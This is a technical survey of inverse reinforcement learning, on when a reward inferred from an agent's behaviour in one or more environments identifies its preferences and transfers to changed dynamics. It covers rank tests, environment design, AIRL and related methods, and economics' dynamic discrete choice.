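| Library, either action | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

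The rank is 4, and the test requires 5. The missing fact is the reward the agent gets for being in the hall, whichever door it takes. In both layouts the agent leaves the hall after one step, so it collects this reward whatever it does, and the reward never affects its choice.

To find out, the observer needs a layout in which the agent can stay in the hall. In layout 4, the left door leads back to the hall and the right door leads to the café. An agent that gets no reward in the hall goes right only about twice as often as left, because waiting one more step reduces its reward only slightly. If the hall is as good as the café, the agent goes each way equally often, and if the hall is better, it mostly goes left. With all three layouts the rank is 8, as the three-environment version of the test requires (3|S| − 1).

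No pair of layouts would have been enough to settle the reward here, however the observer rearranged the doors. Both actions do the same thing inside the rooms, so the matrix never has more than four different rows. In most environments that researchers use, the agent's actions make a difference in more places. Rolland and colleagues drew random transition functions with 18 states and five actions, and the rank reached the required 35 for all 100 random seeds. In a grid of 100 squares, changing how often the agent's moves went astray was enough.

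The observer can also keep the doors where they are and watch a less patient agent with the same tastes. With a discount factor of 0.8, going left in layout 1 is worth only 4 to a café lover but still 9 to an agent that enjoys the left door. Like the swap, this determines the café's reward relative to the library's, but not the hall's own reward.

All of these results assume that the same reward function applies in every environment, with no part that is specific to one of them.

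### Predicting behaviour without knowing the reward

Some rewards can't be determined no matter how many environments the observer sees. Suppose a central system sets the temperature in the building, which changes from day to day regardless of what the agent does. The agent may love warm days or hate them, but this preference adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so it never affects the agent's behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any variable whose next value depends only on its own previous value, even if the variable changes differently in each environment. Such variables are common in economics, where firms face prices and weather they can't control.

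Not knowing the agent's preferences about a variable is harmless as long as the agent still can't control it. If the new building has a thermostat, the observer will need to know what temperature the agent prefers, which it couldn't have learned in the old building because the agent had no control over the temperature there.

The observer often wants to predict the agent's behavior in only one new environment, which suggests a weaker requirement. Rolland and colleagues show that two environments are enough to predict behavior in a third if and only if watching the agent in the third would reveal nothing more about the agent's reward. Equivalently, adding the third environment to the matrix must raise the rank by exactly |S|, the number of unknown values that environment introduces.

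In the hall, layouts 1 and 2 pass this test for a layout where the left door is equally likely to lead to the café or the library and the right door always leads to the library. The rank rises from 4 to 7, and the hall's own reward makes no difference because the agent still can't stay there. For layout 4, the rank rises to 8, so the prediction depends on what the observer doesn't know.

Rolland and colleagues tried this in a grid where the wind pushes the agent one square in a random direction. The agent can't control the wind, so the reward is never fully identifiable. But four agents, each facing a different wind pattern, revealed as much about the reward as five did, and the inferred reward produced the right behaviour under other winds. They suspect that four were enough because of the number of wind directions.

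Their other case is a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. Two versions of the model with different volatility gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed for full identification. That was still enough to predict the firm's behaviour in a third version with at least 15 times the volatility. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment), the same two versions determined all three weights exactly.

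### The same problem in economics

Economists have worked on this problem for decades. Cao and colleagues take their motivation from Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a forecasting model fitted to people's past decisions will fail when the government changes its policy, because people will then decide differently. One response is to estimate what people want and then predict how they would act under the new policy. Economists call this prediction a counterfactual, and the usual framework for it is dynamic discrete choice. Apart from vocabulary, this framework is close to inverse reinforcement learning for soft-optimal agents.

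Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, start from the same count of free payoff numbers as Cao and colleagues, one per state. They then ask which predictions do not depend on those numbers. A prediction does not depend on them if the policy changes some payoffs by a known amount. For example, a toll of 12 on the left door in layout 1 makes going left worth −3 under both the café reward and the left-door reward. The same holds for predictions about removing one of the agent's options.

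A change in where actions lead is generally not safe. If nothing else changes, the prediction is determined only when the following matrix is the same before and after, for every action a compared with some reference action J:

(I − γF_a)(I − γF_J)⁻¹

Here F_a is the table of transition probabilities under action a, and I is the identity matrix. With "right" as the reference action, the entry linking the hall to the café is −9 in layout 1 and 9 in layout 2, so layout 1 alone isn't enough to predict layout 2.

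The effects of percentage changes in payoffs are also hard to predict, because a percentage of an unknown cost is itself unknown. Economists estimating models of firms entering and leaving a market often assume that a closing firm gets nothing for its equipment. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that, under this assumption, the model can explain why firms enter only if the estimated cost of entry is too low, or even negative. A subsidy that covers a percentage of that cost can then appear to have the opposite of its true effect.

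They found a similar reversal in a model of how American farmers use their land. Two versions of the model, with different assumptions about the cost of switching between uses, predicted the same response to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax might cause.

Economists usually assume that payoffs follow a specific formula with few parameters. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that this often makes predictions about changed transitions possible, provided the formula is right. When it doesn't, economists can still report a range of predictions. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, gives methods for calculating the smallest range that the data and assumptions allow.

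In the hall example, such a range depends heavily on the assumptions. From layout 1 alone, the observer can infer only that the right door's advantage in layout 2 is 9 − 2D, which could be any number. But if the observer also assumes that neither door is in itself more than 1 better than the other, the advantage lies between 7 and 11, and the odds that the agent goes right are at least 33 to 1.

### Why the rank isn't enough with finite data

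The rank test assumes that the observer knows the agent's policy exactly. With a finite number of observations, two environments can pass the test and still be almost useless.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states and two actions. The agent gets a reward of 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 0. In the first environment, the next state is state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does, so its behaviour doesn't show which state it prefers. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above 0.

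Suppose the observer gets the reward backwards and concludes that state 1 is worth −1. This reward fits the first environment perfectly and the second almost perfectly. But in a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to stay in state 1, acting on the backwards reward leads to a loss of about 4.81, according to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour.

More data would eventually reveal the mistake, but the observer could need a lot of it. With β at 0.01 and α at 1, the agent chooses the action that favours state 0 about 49.8% of the time, and an agent with the opposite tastes does so about 50.2% of the time. The observer would need to see roughly 190,000 choices in that state to tell the two agents apart with 97.5% reliability.

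Cao and colleagues warned that estimation errors could make the solution unstable when the equations are nearly redundant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this near-redundancy with principal angles. The reward changes that an environment can't detect form a subspace, like a line or a plane through the origin but with one dimension per state. The rank condition tests whether the subspaces of two environments share any direction besides the constants, and principal angles also measure how close they come to sharing one. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on.

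The first angle is always 0, because both subspaces contain the constants. The second, θ₂, is above 0 exactly when the rank condition holds. It is 0 for layouts 1 and 2, and in the two-state example it shrinks towards 0 as β does.

Their Theorem 3.10 turns θ₂ into a guarantee. Suppose that, judged by the inferred reward, the agent's behaviour in each of the two environments is within ε̂ of the best possible. The inferred reward is then ε-transferable to every transition function on the same states and actions, with

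ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)]

The constants η and σ depend on how the agent randomises its choices and on which rewards the observer considers possible. When θ₂ is small, halving it makes the bound four times as large.

The constants can make the bound very weak. For the standard kind of soft-optimal agent, they grow exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks. With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and α at 0.5, just two of the factors in the bound multiply to about 90 million. The observer would therefore have to fit the behaviour almost perfectly for the theorem to guarantee anything useful. But this is a worst-case bound, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour don't know how far it could be tightened.

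In their experiments, the angle θ₂ predicted how well a reward transferred. They inferred rewards from two agents on a windy grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind. They then tested the rewards in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but with the actions reassigned to different directions. Stronger winds made the two training environments more different, which increased θ₂, and the inferred rewards transferred better to both test environments.

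### How one environment can be enough for a small change

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also have a guarantee for an observer who has seen only one environment. By their Theorem 3.11, the inferred reward is ε-transferable to a new environment with

ε = (2/η) × max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²(θ_max) }

Here θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old environment and the new one, and D is now the greatest distance between any two rewards the observer considers possible. θ_max is small when the two transition functions are similar, so a reward learned in one environment is safe to use after a small enough change.

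This result is consistent with the worst-case theorems of Skalse and Abate, though it seems to contradict them, because the two make different assumptions. In those theorems, an arbitrarily small change to the transition function can make two surviving rewards rank policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and Abate allow rewards to be any size and to depend on the next state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour require rewards to depend only on the state and action, which rules out next-state redistribution. They also limit the size of rewards, which makes potential shaping much less dangerous.

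Suppose each door in layout 1 now leads to the wrong room 1% of the time. The café reward and the left-door reward both still predict that the agent will go left. A reward that fits layout 1 would predict that the agent goes right only if it included something like a penalty of more than 441 for using the left door, offset by more than 50 per step in the café. An observer who assumes that no reward or penalty is larger than 100 can rule out such a reward.

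The results also measure different things. Skalse and Abate's distance ignores the size of rewards, so it can be large even when little is at stake, while Theorem 3.11 bounds the actual loss and allows it to be above zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour had earlier shown that a reward learned from one agent can't transfer exactly to all environments near the original, unless the observer considers a narrower class of rewards. A small change is therefore safe when rewards are of moderate size and the observer can accept a small loss, but this doesn't cover the swapped doors, which aren't a small change.

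### Choosing which layouts to watch

An observer who can rearrange the environment can create informative layouts instead of waiting for them. Suppose the agent gets 1 per step in the café and an unknown reward in the library, which is one step away. The observer moves the café farther away one step at a time. If the agent goes to the café when it is four steps away but to the library when the café is five steps away, the library's reward must be between 0.66 and 0.73. Each layout shows only which room is better for the agent, but the distance at which the agent switches lets the observer estimate the library's reward.

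In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider the extreme case of this idea, in which an experimenter can make any action lead anywhere and wants to learn a strictly optimal agent's reward for each state. The experimenter first pairs off the states, lets the agent choose one from each pair, and repeats this with the chosen states until only the best remains. Each round halves the number of candidates. The experimenter finds the worst state in the same way. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best state and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds of the gamble by binary search to find where that state's reward lies between the rewards of the best and worst states.

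Because the experimenter can test all the states at once, the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision. For 1,000 states and a precision of 0.001, about 30 environments are enough. The inferred reward is correct up to a constant and a choice of units, which is the most a strictly optimal agent's behaviour can reveal.

Few experimenters have this much control, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square is worth 10, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. Their greedy method picks the maze that should eliminate the most candidate rewards, even if the agent responds in the least informative way. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's reward was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. With a single maze, the lowest error they could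 get was above 5, more than half the value of the best square.

Ruling out a candidate reward isn't always useful, because doing so may not change how anyone should act. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead pick the environment where the observer's expected loss would be greatest even if it acted as well as its current beliefs allow. Suppose that after layout 1 the observer thinks the café reward and the left-door reward are equally likely. In layout 1 its expected loss is 0, since both rewards recommend the left door. In layout 2 either door has an even chance of losing 9, so the expected loss is 4.5. The observer should therefore watch layout 2 next.

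The method was tested on a maze with three goals and several strips of lava. After three well-chosen mazes, with two demonstrations in each, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. Watching the agent in the same maze three times revealed only the nearest goal, because the agent had no reason to visit the others. Three random mazes also failed to reveal all the goals.

The advantage was less consistent in simulations with continuous movement, which Kleine Buening and colleagues scored on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 matches the demonstrator. In unfamiliar mazes, a reward learned from carefully chosen environments scored 71, against 53 for randomly chosen environments and 52 for a single one. For two simulated walking bodies, random choice did about as well as careful choice. For a simulated swimmer, careful choice scored 69, but cloning the demonstrator's behaviour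 scored 130. The cloned behaviour happened to work under every change in gravity and body shape that they tried, so inferring a reward only added a source of error.

### Active selection with a guarantee

Kleine Buening and colleagues give no guarantee about how many demonstrations their method needs. Villin and colleagues give one for soft-optimal agents and a fixed list of available environments. Their method measures how much each environment would reveal about the reward, based on how strongly the agent's behaviour there would respond to small changes in the reward. An environment is useful if it would reveal more about parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

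This calculation depends on the reward, which is unknown at first. The program therefore starts with a warm-up, observing demonstrations in each environment in turn, and then switches to whichever environment is expected to give the most new information. After the warm-up, the bound on the worst loss across the list shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many dimensions of the reward can be learned from the list, not on how many environments it contains. Cycling through the list has no such guarantee, because it keeps returning to environments that provide no new information.

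For an environment outside the list, the bound has a second term, which comes from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but that no environment on the list reveals. If the list contains only layouts 1 and 2 and the new environment is layout 4, one of these parts is the hall's own reward. No number of demonstrations in the listed environments can reduce this term, so the only way to reduce it is to change the list to include environments that reveal the missing parts.

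Villin and colleagues tested the method on the 100 random mazes with 49 states described earlier. Each demonstration was a single run through one maze. A version that skipped the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of cycling through the mazes with 100. The full method, which used a third of its budget on the warm-up, caught up after about 60. The version without the warm-up worked best, though the theory doesn't cover it, and Villin and colleagues conclude that their warm-up is longer than necessary.

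The program often chose mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues had described unsolvable mazes as yielding no information at all. But a soft-optimal agent in an open maze without a reachable goal wanders at random, and this reveals that all the squares it can reach are equally good. A program that starts with a separate unknown reward for every square and action has to learn this somehow. (An agent walled into a single square would reveal much less.)

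The same thing happens in the hall. Suppose both doors lead to the library, so the agent can't get to the café. A café lover will use each door half the time, while an agent that enjoys the left door will choose it 90 times as often as the right. This layout therefore distinguishes the two agents, which layout 1 could not, even though neither agent gets any coffee.

The earlier test, in which cloning slightly beat a reward inferred from a single environment, compared eight methods in all. Villin and colleagues trained each method on sets of ten random environments with 20 states each. In the "uniformly diverse" sets, a reward learned in any one environment transferred about equally badly to all the others. In the "arbitrarily diverse" sets, some environments were closely related and others were unlike the rest. The table gives the worst-case loss over the 1,000 unfamiliar environments.

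| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active selection, no warm-up | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Active selection after warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' method | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| RIME (imitation from several environments) | 0.049 | 0.245 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |
| Inferred reward, one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
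| GAIL, one environment | 0.266 | 0.961 |

GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the program's own, and rewards the program for fooling it.

Cloning also beat the single-environment reward on the arbitrarily diverse sets. This is probably because a program with an inferred reward makes a new plan in each environment, and so acts on parts of the reward that its one training environment never tested. The clone can't adapt to a new environment, but it avoids this problem because it doesn't plan from a reward.

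In the uniformly diverse sets, seeing several environments cut the loss of an inferred reward from 0.182 to about 0.03, and how the program chose them made little difference. The choice mattered much more in the arbitrarily diverse sets. Going through all ten environments in turn gave a loss of 0.196, barely better than the 0.200 from cloning the behaviour from one of them. Active selection, which concentrated on environments that resembled many of the others and on the most isolated one, brought the loss down to 0.126.

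These experiments suit the theory well because the agents were simulated and exactly soft-optimal, the randomness of their choices was known, and the environments were small enough for exact calculation. The program could also select the environments in which to observe the agents, which someone observing a neighbour or another driver usually can't do. But as Rolland and colleagues point out, the observer doesn't need several agents or a laboratory if the environment changes by itself and the agent adapts. For example, if a driver's usual road closes for a month, anyone who was already watching can see how the driver chooses routes in a second layout.

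## Do rewards learned by algorithms work in changed environments?

The calculations so far require a small number of states and an observer who knows where every action leads. A walking robot's state includes many joint angles and speeds, so nobody can write out its transition function as a table. An observer of such an agent has to learn a reward from samples of its behaviour, usually with neural networks. To test whether the learned reward transfers, researchers use it to train a new policy in a changed environment, then score that policy by the true reward.

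The best-known method is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017. They wanted it to learn a reward that doesn't contain the old environment's transition function.

### How AIRL learns a reward

AIRL builds on GAIL and keeps its classifier, or discriminator. By the end of GAIL's training, the classifier can no longer distinguish the program's behaviour from the agent's, so it gives every step a probability of ½. The same number for every step is useless as a reward, so GAIL produces a policy but no reward.

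AIRL gives the discriminator a particular form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)]

Here D is the estimated probability that a step came from the agent, π is the program's current policy, and f is a function the program learns. The program acts, adjusts f so that D better separates the agent's behaviour from its own, and improves its policy using log D − log(1 − D) as the reward. It repeats this until D is ½ everywhere. At that point exp f equals the agent's policy, so f still contains information about the agent.

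Unfortunately, f contains only the policy. When α is 1, the logarithm of a soft-optimal policy is the advantage function, which is the value of an action minus the value of the state. In layout 1, the café lover goes left 90 times out of 91, so f is −0.01 for going left and −4.5 for going right. Inside the rooms, f is −0.69 for either action because the agent chooses each half the time.

Training a new policy on this f in layout 2 doesn't help. The value of a state for a soft-optimal agent satisfies

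V(s) = log Σ exp[ f(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] ]

where the sum is over actions. If V is 0 everywhere, the right side is the logarithm of the agent's action probabilities added together, which is log 1 = 0. So V = 0 solves the equation whatever the transition function is, and the best policy for f is always the old policy. In layout 2, the program would still go left 90 times as often as right. Without further restrictions, AIRL is therefore just policy copying with an extra step.

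Fu and colleagues' remedy is to split f into a reward term g and a shaping term h:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The h terms have the form of potential shaping, and the program discards them after training. g depends only on the state, so it can't reward the agent for using a particular door.

The hall shows how the split works if we ignore the agent's randomness. Let g be 1 in the café and 0 elsewhere, and let h be the value of each state, which is 10 in the café, 0 in the library and 9 in the hall. Going left to the café then gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and going right to the library gives 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9, which are the correct advantages. Only h depends on where the doors lead, so g still works after somebody swaps them.

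### When a state-only reward transfers

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled if it has the same best policy as the true reward under every transition function in some set. By their Theorem 5.1, a learned reward is disentangled for all transition functions if four conditions hold:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- So does the learned reward.
- The learned reward produces the agent's policy in the training environment.
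- The training environment is decomposable.

Decomposability requires every state to be linked to every other. Two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same place, or if a chain of such links joins them. In layout 1, the café and the library are linked because the hall leads to both, but the hall is linked to neither because nothing leads to it. If the reward depends only on the state, layout 1 is therefore enough to determine how much better the café is than the library. The hall's reward stays unknown, as before, unless the agent can wait there.

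The proof uses links to show that the learned reward differs from the true one only by a constant. The two rewards can differ only by a shaping term, γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), and this term must be the same for every action because neither reward depends on the action. If left leads to the café and right to the library, Φ must be equal in the café and the library. Links extend this equality to the whole environment, so Φ is constant and the shaping term is too.

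This argument works when each action has a deterministic outcome. In a random environment, only the averages of Φ have to agree, and the theorem can fail. In the earlier two-state example, the next state was state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent did. Both states are linked, but an agent rewarded for being in state 1 behaves exactly like one penalized for it. A state-only reward with the wrong sign therefore meets all four conditions and still doesn't transfer. This problem doesn't affect Fu and colleagues' separate proof that AIRL recovers the true reward up to a constant, because that proof assumes deterministic outcomes.

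Theorem 5.2 is the converse: if the true reward is state-only, any reward that is disentangled for all transition functions must also be state-only. The condition on the true reward is needed because a true reward that depends on actions is trivially disentangled with respect to itself. The proof uses an example much like the swapped doors, in which an observer attaches the rewards to the actions that lead into two rooms instead of to the rooms.

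### The blocked path and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues tested transfer on two simulated tasks. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. During training it has to pass to the left of a wall, but in the test it has to pass to the right, so the old route leads to a dead end. In the second, a four-legged robot called an ant learns to run forwards. For the test, the experimenters shrink and disable its two front legs.

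The table gives average scores over five runs, where higher is better. GAIL has no reward to retrain on, so its row gives the score of its old policy used directly in the new environment.

| Method | Altered maze | Disabled ant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL, direct policy transfer | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

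In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. The state-action reward did about as badly as copying, as one would expect if it mostly described the old policy. The state-only reward was a more limited success with the ant, which learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs. No other method achieved this, but the ant scored only 41% of what it could with the true reward.

In both tasks, the state-only version also restricted g to a linear function of the state, while the shaping term was a neural network. This probably helped, because a linear g could encode little detail about the old route.

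Making the reward depend only on the state can worsen imitation even when the environment stays the same. On a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with a state-action reward, while GAIL scored 1,643. The gap was much smaller on the other three tasks. An observer who picked the reward that best reproduced the half-cheetah's training behaviour would have picked the state-action reward, the kind that failed both transfer tests.

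### Why later tests gave different results

Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeated both tests with an "off-policy" version of AIRL, which needs less practice because it also learns from steps that older versions of its policy took. The maze reward transferred, although results varied a lot between runs. The disabled ant never learned to walk. Arnob points out that the original experimenters had also lengthened the ant's two working legs, and suggests that this may have made the task easier.

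Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, blame the learning algorithm instead. They compared an on-policy algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), with an off-policy one, SAC (soft actor-critic), both for learning the reward and for training a new policy on it. They also added tests with two harder maze changes and an ant with legs twice as long. Learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC came close to the true reward's results in all five tests, including the disabled ant. Learning the reward with SAC, as Arnob had done, gave poor results.

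This makes the learning algorithm a more likely explanation for Arnob's failure than the ant's legs. When Zhang and colleagues used PPO both to learn the reward and to train the new policy, the results were good in the simplest maze but fell behind elsewhere. Any low score in this area can therefore mean that the new policy was badly trained, even if the reward was fine.

Their explanation for SAC's poor rewards is less convincing than the experiments. They argue that off-policy learning has to reweight old data and that the weights add noise, but SAC, at least in the form Arnob describes, doesn't use those weights.

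Zhang and colleagues also argue that the environment itself rarely prevents transfer. They find decomposability too strict and hard to check, so they replace it with the condition that P − I has rank |S| − 1. Here P is the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the agent's policy, I is the identity matrix, and |S| is the number of states. Using random matrix theory, they show that if P is drawn at random, then in large environments one singular value of P − I is 0 and all the others are close to 1. The condition therefore holds with high probability, even when P is unknown.

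However, the condition doesn't guarantee transfer. In the two-state example, both rows of P are (0.75, 0.25), and P − I has the required rank of 1, yet an observer can't tell from the agent's behaviour which state it prefers. P averages over the agent's actions, while an observer learns about the reward by comparing what different actions lead to.

The random matrices are also unlike most real layouts because they describe an environment where the agent can get from any state to any other in one step. In a maze, the agent can move only to neighbouring squares. Zhang and colleagues extend the proof to environments with a few obstacles, but in their simulations the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers got wider. Their experiments are better evidence than their theorem that AIRL can transfer.

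### What a state-only reward can't express

A state-only reward cannot represent a penalty that depends on the action, such as the effort of pushing the heavy door in the earlier example. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of both fields, notes that this rules out most economic applications. For example, a firm pays to enter a market and a farmer pays to replant a field, and these costs depend on the action. If g may depend on actions too, the split between g and h is no longer unique, and the guarantee no longer holds.

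Counting the agent's last action as part of its state would let the observer penalize actions, but it would also bring back the original ambiguity. "In the café, having used the heavy door" and "in the café, having used the light door" would be different states, and the observer could give them different rewards. But the observer could also give a reward of 9 for having just used the left door, which is the left-door reward again. Layout 2 would also contain states that never occurred in layout 1, such as being in the café after using the right door.

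### Learning which features matter

Another approach is to change the features the reward depends on. In the hall example, defining the reward in terms of "café" and "library" instead of positions solved the problem, but somebody had to supply those features. In *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, Gui and Doshi (2025) try to learn such features from behaviour in two or more versions of a task.

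In one example, an ant has different legs disabled in each version of the task. The legs move differently in each version, but the torso moves in much the same way, so a reward based on the torso's movement should carry over to a new injury. The TraIRL method trains a neural network, the encoder, to compress the full state into a few numbers, the abstract state. All versions of the task share one encoder, but each has its own decoder to reconstruct the original state. This encourages the encoder to keep what the versions have in common. A discriminator compares the agent's abstract states with the program's, and the program learns a reward over abstract states that reduces the difference.

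The program learned from 50 demonstrations from two versions of each task and none from the test version. The half-cheetah demonstrations came from one body with a disabled rear leg and one with a disabled front leg, and the test body had neither leg disabled. The ant had different pairs of legs disabled in training and in the tests.

| Method | Half-cheetah, no disability | Ant, legs 1 and 3 disabled | Ant, legs 0 and 2 disabled |
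| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TraIRL | 5,835 | 2,918 | 3,157 |
| I2L | 4,513 | 2,585 | 2,618 |
| RIME | 4,061 | 2,191 | 2,188 |
| AIRL-ME | 3,726 | 2,098 | 2,190 |
| Expert in the test version | 6,420 | 3,369 | 3,591 |

I2L and RIME are imitation methods designed for changes in dynamics, and AIRL-ME is Kleine Buening and colleagues' version of AIRL for several environments. TraIRL reached 87% to 91% of the expert's score, while I2L, the best alternative, reached 70% to 77%. I2L did about as well as TraIRL on the training versions, so TraIRL's advantage comes from transfer.

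The theory behind the method is weaker. Gui and Doshi define a reward as transferable if the behaviour it produces in training visits nearly the same abstract states as the best behaviour in the new version. They prove that a reward is transferable if the experts in the two versions visit similar abstract states and the program imitates the training expert well. But the observer can't check the first condition without seeing an expert in the new version. The definition also doesn't limit the loss from optimising the reward in the new version, because it concerns only the behaviour the reward produces in training.

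As evidence for the condition, Gui and Doshi report that training and test experts are much closer in abstract states than in full states. For the half-cheetah with a disabled rear leg, the distance to the test version falls from 2.83 to 0.62. But these distances are in different units, and the distance between the two training versions shrinks by a similar factor. For the ant, the test versions are relatively further away in abstract states. Their distance from the training versions is about 1.6 times the distance between the two training versions in full states, and more than twice that distance in abstract states. The transfer scores are stronger evidence than these distances.

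Gui and Doshi also tested a larger change, from a robot that feeds a disabled person to one that scratches the person's itch. TraIRL scored −3.8, against −10.1 for I2L and −1.2 for the expert. However, they gave every method an added bonus for reaching the new goal. The comparison is still fair, but the learned reward only had to supply a general way of moving the arm to a target, without specifying the target.

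### New combinations of dynamics and goals

TraIRL has trouble when goals vary along with dynamics. Suppose an observer has watched a café lover in layouts 1 and 2 and a library lover in layout 1, and must predict where the library lover will go in layout 2. An observer with explicit rewards can easily combine the library reward with the doors in layout 2 and predict that the agent goes left. A method that learns a single abstraction from whole behaviours may not separate the agent's goal from the layout in which the agent pursued it.

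*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) uses one encoder for the dynamics and another for the goal. The goal encoder learns to give similar codes to states that share a goal under different dynamics, and the dynamics encoder learns to do the same for states that share dynamics but have different goals. The reward for a state is the sum of two similarity scores, one comparing it with typical expert states under the same dynamics and the other with typical expert states for the same goal. Both comparisons use expert states from the same phase of the task, such as standing, walking or running. The program gets the dynamics, goal and phase from the environment.

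On four simulated bodies, ConTraIRL reached 93% to 97% of the expert's score for combinations of dynamics and goals that it hadn't seen in full demonstrations. TraIRL reached 50% to 57%, and the other two methods reached 88% to 92%. When only the dynamics changed and the goal stayed the same, TraIRL and ConTraIRL both reached 96% to 98%. Separate encoders therefore help mainly when the goal changes too.

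These results come with a big caveat, because the program also saw part of the answer. It received 20% of the states from one expert demonstration in the test environment. Gui and colleagues varied this share for the half-cheetah:

| Share of the test demonstration | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConTraIRL's score relative to the expert | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

With no states from the test environment, every method scored between 0.03 and 0.06, so an observer who had never seen the agent in the new combination would have learned almost nothing useful. The form of the reward may partly explain this. Unlike a disentangled reward, it takes the dynamics as an input and rewards the program for visiting states that experts visited under those dynamics, so it describes where experts go more than what they want.

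The test most similar to moving furniture used a simulated robot arm that feeds a person, gives them a drink or scratches an itch, with obstacles placed differently around them. On unseen combinations of obstacles and tasks, ConTraIRL succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 31% for the best alternative and 4% for TraIRL. The difference in average score was smaller, 0.70 against 0.61. Here too, the program had seen some expert states from the test environment.

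### Using the new environment while learning the reward

An observer may have demonstrations only from the original environment but also have records of what actions lead to in the new one. A hospital, for example, might know how its own patients respond to treatments but have expert decisions only from another hospital. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how best to combine the two kinds of data.

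The observer can make errors in the new environment because it misjudges where actions lead there or because it learned the wrong reward from the old one. The obvious method, which Hao and colleagues call modular, learns the reward first and then treats it as correct when planning, so any error in the learned reward carries over into the plan.

Their coupled method solves the equations for both environments together. A simple example shows how this can help. Suppose part of the reward calculation requires a number q that satisfies q = 1 + 0.9q, so the right answer is 10. A program that stops early might return 9.5. Substituting 9.5 into the right side gives 1 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 9.55, which leaves a gap, or residual, of 0.05. Dividing the residual by 1 − 0.9 gives 0.5, the amount by which the program's answer is too low.

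The modular method does not correct for this gap and passes on 9.5. Hao and colleagues prove that the coupled method corrects for such gaps to a first approximation. The joint equations make this correction automatically because they penalise errors in the old environment according to how much those errors would affect values in the new one.

Other errors remain. If the observer wrongly estimates that the agent has a 1% chance of ending up somewhere worthless at each step, the equation becomes q = 1 + 0.891q, which gives q ≈ 9.17. This leaves no gap, so nothing indicates that the answer is wrong. The coupled method also can't resolve the ambiguity in the reward. Hao and colleagues use a fixed convention, such as setting the reward for "no treatment" in advance, to choose one of the rewards that fit the behaviour, and they assume that this reward applies in both environments. Villin and colleagues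 instead reduce the ambiguity by choosing which environments to observe.

Hao and colleagues tested both methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight treatment combinations. They changed how patients respond, the discount factor, and the randomness of choices. With 2,500 simulated patients from the old environment and 25,000 from the new one, coupling cut the squared error in the estimated value of states from 83.4 to 6.7. But the loss from acting on the estimates fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, about 2%. Coupling mostly improved predictions of how well patients would do, and rarely changed which treatment looked best.

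Reward error can be misleading. A variant of the coupled method had a squared error of 18.6 in the reward, compared with 5.6 for the modular method, yet its loss was also 0.168.

### Simulated experts and modest changes

All these transfer experiments use simulated experts, so the experimenters know the true reward and can measure the loss. Simulation also makes the reward easier to infer, because the expert has one fixed reward and its behavior roughly fits the algorithm's assumptions. A person who gets tired, or who doesn't know that a path has closed, would be harder to learn from.

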